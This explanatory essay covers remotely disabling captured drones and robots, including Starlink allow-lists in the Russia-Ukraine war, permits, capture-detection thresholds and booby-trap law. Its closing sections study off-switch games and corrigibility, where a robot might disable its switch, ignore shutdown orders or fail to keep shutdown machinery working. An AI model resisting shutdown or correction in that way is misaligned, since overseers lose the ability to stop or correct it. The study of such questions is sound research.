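An explosion destroys information quickly but unreliably, since it may throw a memory chip clear of the wreck intact. The most extreme example of destroying a weapon to prevent its capture may be a French nuclear test in the Algerian desert in April 1961. Bellovin describes the test as a way to get rid of the bomb before mutinous generals could take it, though historians disagree about how much the mutiny affected the timing.

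How a robot should detect its own capture is a separate problem, but the answer affects which method of disablement to choose. If a false alarm erases a robot's keys, the owner can reload them in minutes. Fire damage is permanent, and a robot that burns its computer at sea will probably sink.

### Electronics that fall apart

In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Vanishing Programmable Resources to develop electronics that work normally until a signal makes them disintegrate. Two years later, researchers at PARC, a Xerox laboratory in California, demonstrated a chip on tempered glass. Tempering locks stress into the glass, so a crack spreads through the whole piece. When the researchers shone a laser on a sensor, a small heater cracked the glass and the chip broke into tiny fragments within about ten seconds.

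DARPA also sought, in a follow-on programme called ICARUS, small delivery gliders that would carry up to three pounds of supplies and vanish within four hours of landing. Researchers had already made plastics that turn from a solid directly into a gas.

Unlike erasing keys, shattering the chip leaves no encrypted memory for a laboratory to store. It is also much safer for a finder than a fire or an explosive charge. But the PARC chip needed power for its heater and a signal to start it, so a captor who disconnected the battery in time could have kept the chip whole. Such chips would also have to survive the vibration and temperature changes of ordinary use, since one accidental crack destroys the computer. There is no public evidence that the American military has put them into service.

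### Russia shoots down its own drone

An operator can also destroy a lost machine with another weapon. On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone about the size of a fighter jet, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Most analysts think its operators had lost control of it and wanted to keep Ukraine from capturing it intact. Russia hasn't publicly explained what happened, and it is not known whether the drone had a self-destruct system that failed or had none.

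The wreck fell in Ukrainian-held territory. Ukrainian specialists recovered large pieces and later published a list of the foreign-made chips inside. Shooting the drone down probably deprived Ukraine of a flyable aircraft and may have destroyed the data on board, but it didn't protect the materials or the parts. The United States similarly bombed a crashed drone in Iraq, in a strike that Bellingcat examined. Both attacks required an aircraft close enough to reach the drone in time, and a robot under the sea or on another planet will rarely have one nearby.

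### When self-destruction becomes a booby-trap

An explosive charge that goes off when somebody opens a robot's case may legally be a booby-trap. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* defines a booby-trap as a device made or adapted "to kill or injure" that functions unexpectedly when a person disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. A charge just strong enough to crack a chip inside a sturdy case probably doesn't meet that definition. If the charge can take off a finger, its builder will have trouble arguing that it was meant only to destroy the chip.

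The protocol bans outright any booby-trap attached to medical equipment or transport, children's toys, food, a wounded or dead person, or an animal or its carcass. This rules out booby-trapping a drone that delivers blood or a tracking tag on an animal. The protocol also bans booby-traps in the form of harmless-looking portable objects specifically designed and constructed to contain explosives. A small quadcopter with a purpose-built explosive compartment could fall under this ban, especially if it has no visible weapon. A clear warning on the case wouldn't protect a child who can't read, though it would help the owner argue that the explosion wasn't unexpected.

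In towns where ground forces are not fighting or about to fight, soldiers may use booby-traps only on or close to a military objective, or with measures to protect civilians, such as warning signs, sentries or fences. They must also record exactly where each one is and how it works. An operator can hardly record the location of a drone that comes down somewhere unknown. All of these rules apply to armed conflict on land, so a company surveying a pipeline in peacetime would instead have to follow ordinary criminal and explosives law, which would be stricter in most countries.

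Mines may have anti-handling devices, which set the mine off when someone tampers with it. But if a mine deactivates itself, its anti-handling device must not be able to work after the mine has deactivated. A robot's designer could apply the same rule to any part that might hurt someone by powering it from a battery that runs out before the robot's main battery.

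## Disabling a unit over a network

Remote disablement means making a unit inoperable from a distance, either by sending a command or by withholding a permission. An operator with a link to the unit can see what it is doing and decide whether to stop it. By contrast, a mine's timer needs no outside contact, but it works the same way whether an owner or a captor holds the mine. Engineers build remote disablement in three main ways, and jamming affects each differently.

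### Stop commands, allow-lists and permits

A stop command is a message that tells a unit to shut down. The operator signs it so that nobody else can send one. It works only if the operator notices that something is wrong and the message reaches the unit. A captor can block it with a jammer or by wrapping the antenna in foil, and the unit will keep working. The unit's software also has to carry out the command, which is a separate problem in machines that plan their own actions.

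An allow-list is a list of the units that a network will serve. The satellite, phone mast or server at the network's end of the link refuses all others. A captor can't alter the list by opening the unit, because the list isn't stored there. However, the network can withhold only what it provides, so a drone that carries its own maps and targeting software will lose its video link but keep flying. A captured unit that was already on the list also stays there until somebody removes it, just as a captured drone's keys remain valid in its fleet until somebody revokes them.

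A permit is a signed authorisation that names the unit and an expiry time. The unit stops working if no new permit arrives before then. The operator disables the unit by sending nothing, so a captor who cuts the link only ensures that the permit expires. The expiry time works like the timer that a treaty requires in scattered mines, except that the operator can keep extending it.

| Design | Who must act to disable a captured unit | What the captor gains by cutting the link | What jamming does to a unit still in its operator's hands |
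|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The operator, after noticing the capture | The command never arrives | No direct effect |
| Allow-list | The network, which refuses unlisted units automatically; the operator must first remove a listed one | Nothing, because the unit loses the service anyway | Cuts off the service until the jamming ends |
| Permit | Nobody if the link is down; otherwise the operator must refuse to renew | At most the time left on the permit | Disables the unit if the jamming outlasts the permit |

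A unit needs the correct time to check whether its permit has expired. If it gets the time from satellites, a captor can send false signals that keep its clock at yesterday's date. If its clock runs only while the unit is switched on, a captor can spread 24 hours of use over a month. A clock with its own battery, inside the tamper-resistant part of the computer, avoids both problems. The unit also needs signed boot, or a workshop can load software that doesn't check for a permit. It needs encryption as well, because a permit doesn't protect stored data.

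### How long a permit should last

Suppose that a unit renews its permit continuously while it has a link, so that a full permit of length *T* remains whenever the link drops. A captor who cuts the link then has a working unit for at most *T*. If the link stays up, the operator keeps renewing the permit until somebody notices the capture, so the captor has the unit for that time plus up to *T*. (An operator who notices while the link is up can also send a stop command, which removes the extra wait.)

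A short permit therefore limits what a captor can do, but it also causes more false stops, in which a unit shuts down although its operator still has it. If outages last *d* on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an outage outlasts the permit is

probability of a false stop = exp(−*T*/*d*)

If outage lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of six hours, the probability that an outage outlasts a 24-hour permit is exp(−4), or 1.8 per cent. A unit that has one outage a day will therefore stop by mistake nearly seven times a year.

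| Permit length | Chance of a false stop per outage | False stops a year, at one outage a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 13.5% | 49 |
| 24 hours | 1.8% | 6.7 |
| 36 hours | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| 48 hours | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| 72 hours | 0.0006% | 0.002 |

A 72-hour permit makes false stops negligible, but it gives the captor three times as long as a 24-hour permit does. An operator who can tolerate one false stop a year can set *T* to *d* × ln(365), or about 35 hours.

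These figures depend heavily on the exponential distribution, which makes very long outages extremely rare. Suppose instead that outages average three hours in 95 per cent of cases and 63 hours in the other 5 per cent, perhaps because of storms or broken antennas. The overall average is still six hours, but a 72-hour permit fails in 1.6 per cent of outages, or nearly six times a year. An operator needs records of the longest outages because the average alone may not show that they occur.

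An enemy can also choose how long an outage lasts. If a fleet uses 24-hour permits, a jammer that runs for 24 hours disables every unit in range without capturing any. Designers can reduce the damage by setting a different permit lifetime for each function. A drone might need a permit less than an hour old to release a weapon but one less than three days old to navigate, so that a jammed drone can still fly home. An expired permit should also prevent the next take-off rather than stop the motors in flight.

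### The Starlink drones

In February 2026 SpaceX introduced an allow-list for a whole country. The company runs Starlink, which provides internet access through more than 11,000 satellites and small dishes called terminals. US sanctions prohibit selling Starlink to Russia, but Russian forces got terminals through importers who activated the accounts under other people's names in third countries, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). Most of these terminals were bought rather than captured, but SpaceX, like the owner of a captured drone, had to shut out machines identical to those its legitimate customers used.

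Russia had used Starlink for communication between fixed positions since at least 2023, and late in 2025 its forces began putting terminals on large numbers of drones. A satellite link is hard to jam from the ground and works far beyond the range of an ordinary radio. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) gives the cheap Molniya drone an average range of 30 kilometres, but reports that Molniyas with Starlink helped Russian pilots hit vehicles on a main supply road up to 100 kilometres behind the front. A larger drone, the BM-35, could fly up to 500 kilometres with a terminal. On 26 January, Russian forces reportedly flew BM-35s over Kyiv for more than four hours.

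Worried about capture, Russian engineers added explosives to some Molniya drones in January to destroy their Starlink terminals if Ukrainian forces brought the drones down.

On 27 January Russian drones hit a passenger train in Ukraine's Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. The Insider calls the attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Starlink drones, but the drones that hit the train may not have used Starlink. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist who examined the V2U's modem, thought they had more likely used a mesh network, in which drones relay signals to one another.

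### Speed limits, then a list

SpaceX's first measure, in place by 31 January, cut off terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. This was quick to introduce because nobody had to identify the user, and it would have stopped a BM-35, which flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour. But it also cut off Ukrainian drones. Beskrestnov, who by then was advising the defence minister, called the limit a temporary emergency measure and apologised to the affected units, as Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* reports. Ukrainian terminals with access to Starshield, the military version of the service, kept working, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

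The allow-list followed on 2 February. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, explains that Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX enforces it on the network. Civilians register their terminals at post offices and government service centres, and soldiers register through DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management system. On 4 and 5 February, Russian military bloggers reported that terminals were failing along the whole front.

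The best measure of the effect of disconnecting the Russian army from Starlink is internet traffic. Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell sharply on 4 February and settled at 25 to 30 per cent of its earlier level, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. The article cites the network analyst Doug Madory and figures from Cloudflare, an internet company that can see much of the world's traffic.

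The figures don't show whose traffic disappeared. The Washington Times (2026) puts the number of Russian terminals in the thousands, while The Insider estimates that Ukraine has about 200,000 terminals, only half of which came through official channels. Russian terminals could account for the whole drop only if they carried far more data than the average terminal. That is possible, since drone video uses a lot of data, but some of the missing traffic probably belonged to people who hadn't registered.

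### Did it change the fighting?

Beskrestnov called the cut-off a "catastrophe" for the Russians and said their command had collapsed. Several Russian bloggers described similar trouble, and one wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. A Ukrainian communications specialist told The Insider that the Russians opposite him had switched to radios and field telephones.

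Alexei Krivoruchko, a Russian deputy defence minister, said the Starlink cut-off hadn't affected the intensity or effectiveness of Russia's drone forces. Valery Tishkov, who heads military communications, said that only individual units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. The bloggers' complaints make these claims hard to believe, because the bloggers support the war and had little reason to invent a Russian failure.

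Ukraine's evidence of fewer attacks is weaker than it looks. Its general staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week, but the average over January and February was about 180 a day, so the 1 February count was unusually high. Ukrainian forces also attacked in the south and by one estimate retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. The Insider mentions a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometres, and notes that Ukraine had moved large forces into the area, which may explain part of the advance.

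Ukrainian officers disagreed at the time about the shutdown's effect. In Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, a deputy battalion commander said that Russian assaults had slowed but not stopped, while the chief of staff of the Azov Corps had noticed no change. The effect on long-range drones was probably clearer, because they had no good substitute for the satellite link. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that after 4 February, Rubikon, the Russian unit that flew many of these drones, stopped naming the places it had hit. That may reflect the loss of Starlink, but the unit might have had other reasons to keep quiet. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front had become 20 to 40 per cent less effective.

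The block also cut off some of the people it was meant to protect. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) report in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* that Tetiana Chornovol, a Ukrainian officer, said two of her combat positions had lost communication. Another Ukrainian drone pilot, who had registered his terminal at once, had no trouble. Many units had acquired terminals privately, and one soldier told Euromaidan Press that half of the equipment was not officially recorded. Soldiers had resisted earlier attempts to count their terminals because they feared commanders would confiscate them. An allow-list therefore works badly when owners have a reason to hide their terminals.

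### Getting back onto the list

Clerks and local officials decide who gets onto the list that SpaceX checks terminals against. Within weeks, Russian forces were advertising for people in Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. The Ukrainian defence ministry said the Russians were trying to build a network of such people (Thubron, 2026, *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff*). Militarnyi reports that Russia has also blackmailed the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war into registering terminals.

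Ukraine's security service has announced several arrests over the registration of terminals. It accused a man in Dnipro of organising the registration of more than 1,000 at post offices using other people's details, according to Censor.NET's *Russian agent detained who verified over 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia*. Censor.NET's *SSU has exposed two Russian collaborators* reports that two people in Kyiv allegedly registered 76 using forged passports and the help of a post office employee. In August 2026 the service detained a man accused of registering 27 in the front-line city of Izium. These are accusations by one side in a war, but the alleged method is the same each time.

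The service says it blocked the terminals in the Dnipro and Kyiv cases. Registering many terminals through one agent is efficient for Russia, but the scheme is easy to undo after an arrest because investigators can trace every terminal that agent registered. Such schemes would not show up in the national traffic figures. A thousand terminals are only half a per cent of the 200,000 in the country, though they are enough to guide many drones.

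Russian drones can also avoid the list by using another network. Some carry Ukrainian SIM cards and send data through local mobile phone masts, and others use mesh networks. A Ukrainian brigade commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expected no adequate replacement for three to five years. The estimates may differ because relays and phone networks can restore part of the service fairly quickly, but a constellation like Starlink takes years to build.

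### The tractors from Melitopol

Unlike a Starlink terminal, which is useless without Starlink's satellites, a tractor works without a network, so its maker needs a lock inside the machine to disable it if it is stolen.

In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, took farm machinery from a John Deere dealership. CNN reported that the 27 stolen machines were worth nearly $5 million and included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some of the machines went to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away. The owners tracked the machines by GPS, and when the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's account came from an unnamed contact of the dealership and didn't explain how the lock worked.

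The lock probably worked because the thieves didn't expect it. If it was a stop command, it had to reach the harvesters through their mobile or satellite connection, and anyone who removed the antenna first would have kept a working machine. A permit that expired unless renewed over the network would have stopped the machines even without an antenna. But it would also stop a legitimate owner's harvester during a long enough phone network outage, and a farmer who loses a week at harvest time may lose much of the year's income.

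The dealership's contact said that the thieves had found people who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts. A bypass may have been possible. American farmers had been buying modified John Deere software from Eastern Europe for years to repair their own tractors, and in August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated that he had taken complete control of a John Deere tractor's touchscreen computer. It isn't publicly known whether anyone in Chechnya got the harvesters to run.

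### When somebody else controls the switch

Anyone who can disable a machine remotely can also disable it while its owner still has it. This happened to Ukraine with the same satellites that it had persuaded SpaceX to stop Russia from using.

In late September 2022, Elon Musk ordered SpaceX engineers to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the region, according to three people quoted in Reuters' *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround a Russian position failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

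On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones with Starshield terminals began to lose their connections above 160 km/h. Meduza reports that the limit fell to 60 to 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. The limit came during a dispute over Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries, which President Trump wanted to end. The Ukrainian defence ministry announced on 24 October that full speed had returned, but drone units say they have again met a limit of about 160 km/h since 10 November, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. Military sources in Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* say the restriction applies only over Russian-occupied territory.

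Nobody has admitted imposing these limits. Officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* said the October order came from the White House, but a senior American official said the president never made such a request. Musk said the US government decides how Starshield works. After the November reports, SpaceX said nothing had changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026).

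On 2 December, Ukraine's foreign minister said the speed limits were still in place, and the US secretary of state said he had checked Starlink and found it working, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*. Both statements could be true, because a speed limit would stop a terminal from working on a fast drone but not on a table.

A speed limit is milder than switching the terminals off, but it still makes drones less effective. Ukrainian interceptor drones limited to 160 kilometres an hour can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones, and slower attack drones are easier to shoot down. A pilot told Mint that he now needs more drones to hit each target. Ukrainian units have tried mesh networks, mobile networks and an Israeli satellite service, but their drones often have to go back to the manufacturer before they can use another system. An operator who wants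 an alternative network should therefore build it in from the start.

The maker of a machine can also have access that its owner doesn't know about. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach it. Ruter found that Yutong could remotely access the bus's battery and power controls to diagnose faults and update software. In theory, Yutong could use this access to stop the bus, though not to drive it. Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused this access, and the company said it follows the laws of the countries where its buses operate. A Dutch bus in the same tests couldn't receive software updates over the air. Ruter said that an operator could disconnect the Yutong bus by removing its SIM card, but that would also stop legitimate updates.

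Strangers can sometimes use the maker's access too. In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undisclosed remote-access service that let outsiders find and control robots connected to the internet. That September they described a flaw in newer models, including a humanoid, that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. An infected robot could also infect others nearby without human help. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

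None of these robots had left its owner's possession. Someone else who can operate a robot's remote switch has effective control of it without seizing it. The switch may also affect every robot of the same model at once, whereas a thief has to take robots one at a time.

### Proving who sent the command

The unit needs to check who sent a stop command so that strangers can't use one. Spacecraft designers have worked on this problem for decades, because anyone with a big enough antenna can send a signal to a satellite, and nobody can visit the satellite to repair the damage from a false command.

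In a typical design, the control centre and the spacecraft share a secret key. The control centre calculates a short code from the key, the command and a counter that goes up with every message. The spacecraft repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. It also ignores any command whose counter is no higher than that of the last command it accepted. Without the counter, an enemy could record a genuine command to switch off a transmitter and send it again a year later.

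NASA's 2019 *Space System Protection Standard* (NASA-STD-1006) requires projects to encrypt their commands to at least Level 1 of FIPS 140. Level 1 offers weak physical protection, but that weakness matters much less in orbit than on a battlefield. If the main command link uses encryption, any backup link must at least authenticate its commands. Otherwise an attacker could send commands over the backup. The standard also requires spacecraft that rely on outside navigation signals to cope with losing them.

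In 2011 a US congressional commission reported that someone had interfered twice in 2008 with Terra, a NASA Earth-observation satellite. Both times the intruder completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent no commands.

Authentication can also lock out the owner. If the spacecraft's memory fails and it loses the key or the counter, it may permanently reject genuine commands. Authentication also cannot detect a mistake by the control centre. In July 2023 NASA engineers sent Voyager 2 a faulty command that turned its antenna two degrees away from the Earth, and they lost contact. They restored contact two weeks later by sending a very strong signal from a dish in Australia. If that had failed, the probe would have turned its antenna back towards the Earth in October, in one of the automatic resets it performs several times a year.

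After a long silence, a unit with a permit shuts down, whereas Voyager's reset tries to restore contact. That was the right choice for a probe that nobody was likely to capture or able to replace. A battlefield drone faces the opposite risks, since an enemy may well capture it and its owner can build another.

### What the American directive requires

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. It also applies the department's principles for artificial intelligence, which require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

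The directive doesn't require deactivation to work over a radio link, or the link to stay up throughout a mission. A weapon that its crew can deactivate before launch but not in flight may therefore meet the wording on procedures, though the principle about unintended behaviour seems to require more. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every target.

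Another rule, which applies even without a link, requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else to break off the attack or ask its operator before continuing. The time limit works much like a permit that the operator issues at launch and never renews. After that time, a captured weapon should no longer attack, provided that the captor hasn't changed its clock or software.

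The area limit is easier to defeat, because spoofed satellite positions can lead a weapon to attack outside its permitted area. The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to work as expected against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures. It also calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the possible consequences of outside interference, but it lets designers choose the mechanisms.

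## Deciding that a unit has been captured, and whose orders it should follow

Most locks, erasure circuits and stop commands work only after a person or the unit's own software decides that the unit has been captured. Without a link to the operator, the software has to decide from sensor data, and if it wrongly detects a capture, it disables a machine that the operator still has.

### What the sensors pick up

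A unit can use a switch under the cover or a light sensor to detect that someone has opened its case. A sealed underwater vehicle can use a gauge that measures the air pressure inside its hull. An accelerometer registers lifting and towing. The navigation software can detect when satellite positions disagree with the inertial system. The radio records how long it has been since the unit last received a signal from its operator.

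All of these signals also have innocent causes.

| Signal | Capture that would cause it | Innocent events that look the same | What might tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case opens | A workshop removes the cover | A technician changes a battery, or a collision cracks the hull | A signed maintenance notice sent beforehand |
| The unit moves unexpectedly | A boat tows it away | Waves, a shark bite, or a crew rescuing a drifting buoy | How long the movement lasts and where it leads |
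| Position estimates disagree | An enemy sends false satellite signals | The inertial system drifts, or signals reflect off a cliff | A third source, such as a camera view of a known landmark |
| The link goes silent | A captor jams it or wraps the antenna in foil | A storm, a broken antenna, or a fault in the operator's own equipment | Whether nearby units have lost their links too |

Sensor readings are more informative in combination. A drone that moves along a road at 60 kilometres an hour with its motors off is almost certainly in a vehicle, though the vehicle could belong to its own recovery crew. A captor who takes over a drone by radio doesn't open the case or lift the drone, so only the navigation checks have much chance of detecting the takeover.

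### Weighing a false stop against a missed capture

Let *p* be the probability that a captor has the unit, *C* the cost of a false stop, and *L* the loss that the operator avoids by disabling a unit that really is in a captor's hands. Disabling the unit has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the operator pays *C* only if nobody has captured it. Leaving it on has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Disabling is the cheaper choice when

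*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a missed capture and a false stop would be equally harmful, the unit should shut down once capture is more likely than not. If a missed capture would be 20 times as harmful as a false stop, the unit should shut down once the probability of capture exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. If it would be five times as harmful, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent.

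*L* includes only the losses that disabling the unit would prevent. If the captor has already copied the maps, erasing them prevents nothing, so a late alarm is a weaker reason to disable the unit than an early one. *C* also depends on where the unit is. A false stop might delay a wheeled robot in a warehouse by ten minutes, but a drone stopped over the sea would be lost.

### How much one alarm proves

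Suppose that a captor seizes a unit on one mission in 1,000, and that the unit's sensor raises an alarm in 95 per cent of captures and in 1 per cent of missions without a capture. Over 100,000 missions, the 100 captures will produce 95 alarms and the other 99,900 missions will produce 999 false ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, so there is an 8.7 per cent chance that a unit raising an alarm has been captured.

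That is enough to justify disabling the unit if *L* is 20 times *C*. About 91 per cent of the shutdowns will be mistaken, but the operator would lose an average of 1.74*C* for each alarm the unit ignored, compared with 0.91*C* if it shut down. If *L* is only five times *C*, the average loss from ignoring an alarm falls to 0.43*C*, and the unit should keep working.

A second sensor with the same error rates makes alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first one's. It confirms about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so two alarms mean a 90 per cent chance of capture. But one hard landing can set off both a motion sensor and a switch under the cover. If half of the events that cause a false alarm in one sensor also cause one in the other, two alarms mean only a 15 per cent chance of capture, which isn't enough to justify disabling the unit when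 *L* is five times *C*.

The result also depends on where the unit operates. If a drone comes down behind enemy lines, the chance that it has been captured might be one in ten before any alarm. A single alarm would raise that chance to 91 per cent.

Silence is weak evidence of capture for most units. If the link fails in 90 per cent of captures but also in 20 per cent of ordinary missions, silence raises the chance of capture from one in 1,000 to only about one in 220. If the link fails in only one ordinary mission in 1,000, silence raises the chance to 47 per cent. An operator therefore needs to know how often the link fails without a capture before programming a unit to react to silence.

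The error rates have to cover a whole mission. If the software checked a sensor every hour, a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

The detection rate is the hardest figure to trust, because engineers measure it in tests, but a real captor will try to avoid setting off the sensor. If the captor's careful handling cuts detection to 30 per cent, 70 captures in 100 go unnoticed, and when an alarm does go off, the chance that the unit has been captured is only 2.9 per cent. An enemy who knows the threshold can also trigger alarms to make the units disable themselves, perhaps by jamming a fleet and sending it false positions.

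### From holding still to self-destruction

A unit has options between carrying on as normal and destroying itself. It can hold, which means pausing its task and doing nothing dangerous. It can lock, which means ignoring every order until somebody proves their authority. It can also erase its keys or physically destroy its memory.

The same rule gives a threshold for each step if *C* is the extra cost and *L* is the extra saving compared with the previous step. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with the cost of a mistaken hold set at 1.

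| Step | Extra cost if the operator still has the unit | Extra loss avoided if a captor has it | Probability of capture needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| Lock | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| Erase the keys | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Destroy the memory | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

With these costs, one alarm (an 8.7 per cent chance of capture) makes the unit hold. Two alarms from sensors that tend to fail together (15 per cent) make it lock, and two independent alarms (90 per cent) make it erase its keys. Destroying the unit requires still stronger evidence, because it costs the operator far more and adds little once the keys are gone.

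The loss from a mistake depends on the situation. A drone that erases its keys at its base can get them back in minutes, but a vehicle that does so on the seabed may have to abandon its mission. If that makes the loss from a mistaken erasure ten times as large, the threshold for erasing rises from 33 to 83 per cent. The loss from destroying a unit should include the harm it might do to a fisherman or a child. Valuing that harm at 100,000 would put the threshold for an explosive charge at 99.95 per cent, a level of certainty that a few cheap sensors can't provide.

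Holding gives the unit time to take more readings, but it also gives a captor time to disconnect the battery. One solution is to set a deadline, after which the unit erases its keys unless it has received a signed all-clear. Jamming or a storm will sometimes block the all-clear, and the unit will then erase its keys even if no one has captured it. A ground robot can hold by stopping where it is, but an aircraft needs something like a lost-link procedure, which an enemy can exploit.

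### The off-switch game

A locked unit needs a way to decide whose orders to accept. If it obeys whoever controls the channel, it will obey its captor, but judging each order on its merits may lead it to refuse its operator. AI safety researchers have studied a similar choice, usually without considering capture.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a robot will let a human switch it off as a game between the two. The robot can carry out a planned action without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot is programmed to choose the option with the highest expected value for the human.

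Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Acting without asking is worth zero on average, and so is switching off. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +1 and stops it when it is worth −1, so waiting is worth 0.5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action might be good or bad.

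The proof works because the human's choice gives the robot information about *U*. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

People also make mistakes. In the paper's model of a fallible human, the probability of allowing an action is

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 1, the human allows an action worth +1 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.23 if the action is equally likely to be good or bad. But if the robot is already 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting without asking is worth 0.8 and waiting only 0.63. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

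A robot that is very unsure what people want will defer readily, but it will also be less useful. In the model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If it had other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

### Objections to the game

The main result depends on the robot already having the right aim. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that programming a robot to pursue a human's interests is itself a difficult, unsolved problem. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons a robot might not defer. The robot might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

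Programming errors can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot with a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in the formula that scores its actions. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. That reduces the average result by 2.5, which exceeds the robot's best outcome of 2. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9. Carey argues that safety should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the robot's entire model of human wishes. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works.

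Another difficulty is that the robot may have information its operator lacks, as is usual for a unit working far away. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that will delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

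| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code the assistant has. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always deferring therefore isn't the best policy, even when the human is perfectly rational.

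Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. But if the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without making the outcome worse. A unit could therefore reduce any loss from deferring by sending its operator everything it has observed, but a slow or jammed link would prevent this.

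### Willingness to be corrected

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. It must not deceive them, should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and must build only machines that can also be corrected. They also argue that uncertainty about human wishes isn't enough to make a machine corrigible. A machine programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and investigate, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

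They examined a method that makes a machine indifferent to its shutdown button. The machine scores outcomes with a formula *U*ₙ during normal work and another, *U*ₛ, after someone presses the button. The programmers add a correction *f* to the second score:

*f* = expected *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button − expected *U*ₛ if somebody does

The machine's expected score is then the same either way, so it gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. It does shut down when someone presses the button. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so it wouldn't take even a slightly inconvenient step to make sure that machinery it controls can be stopped.

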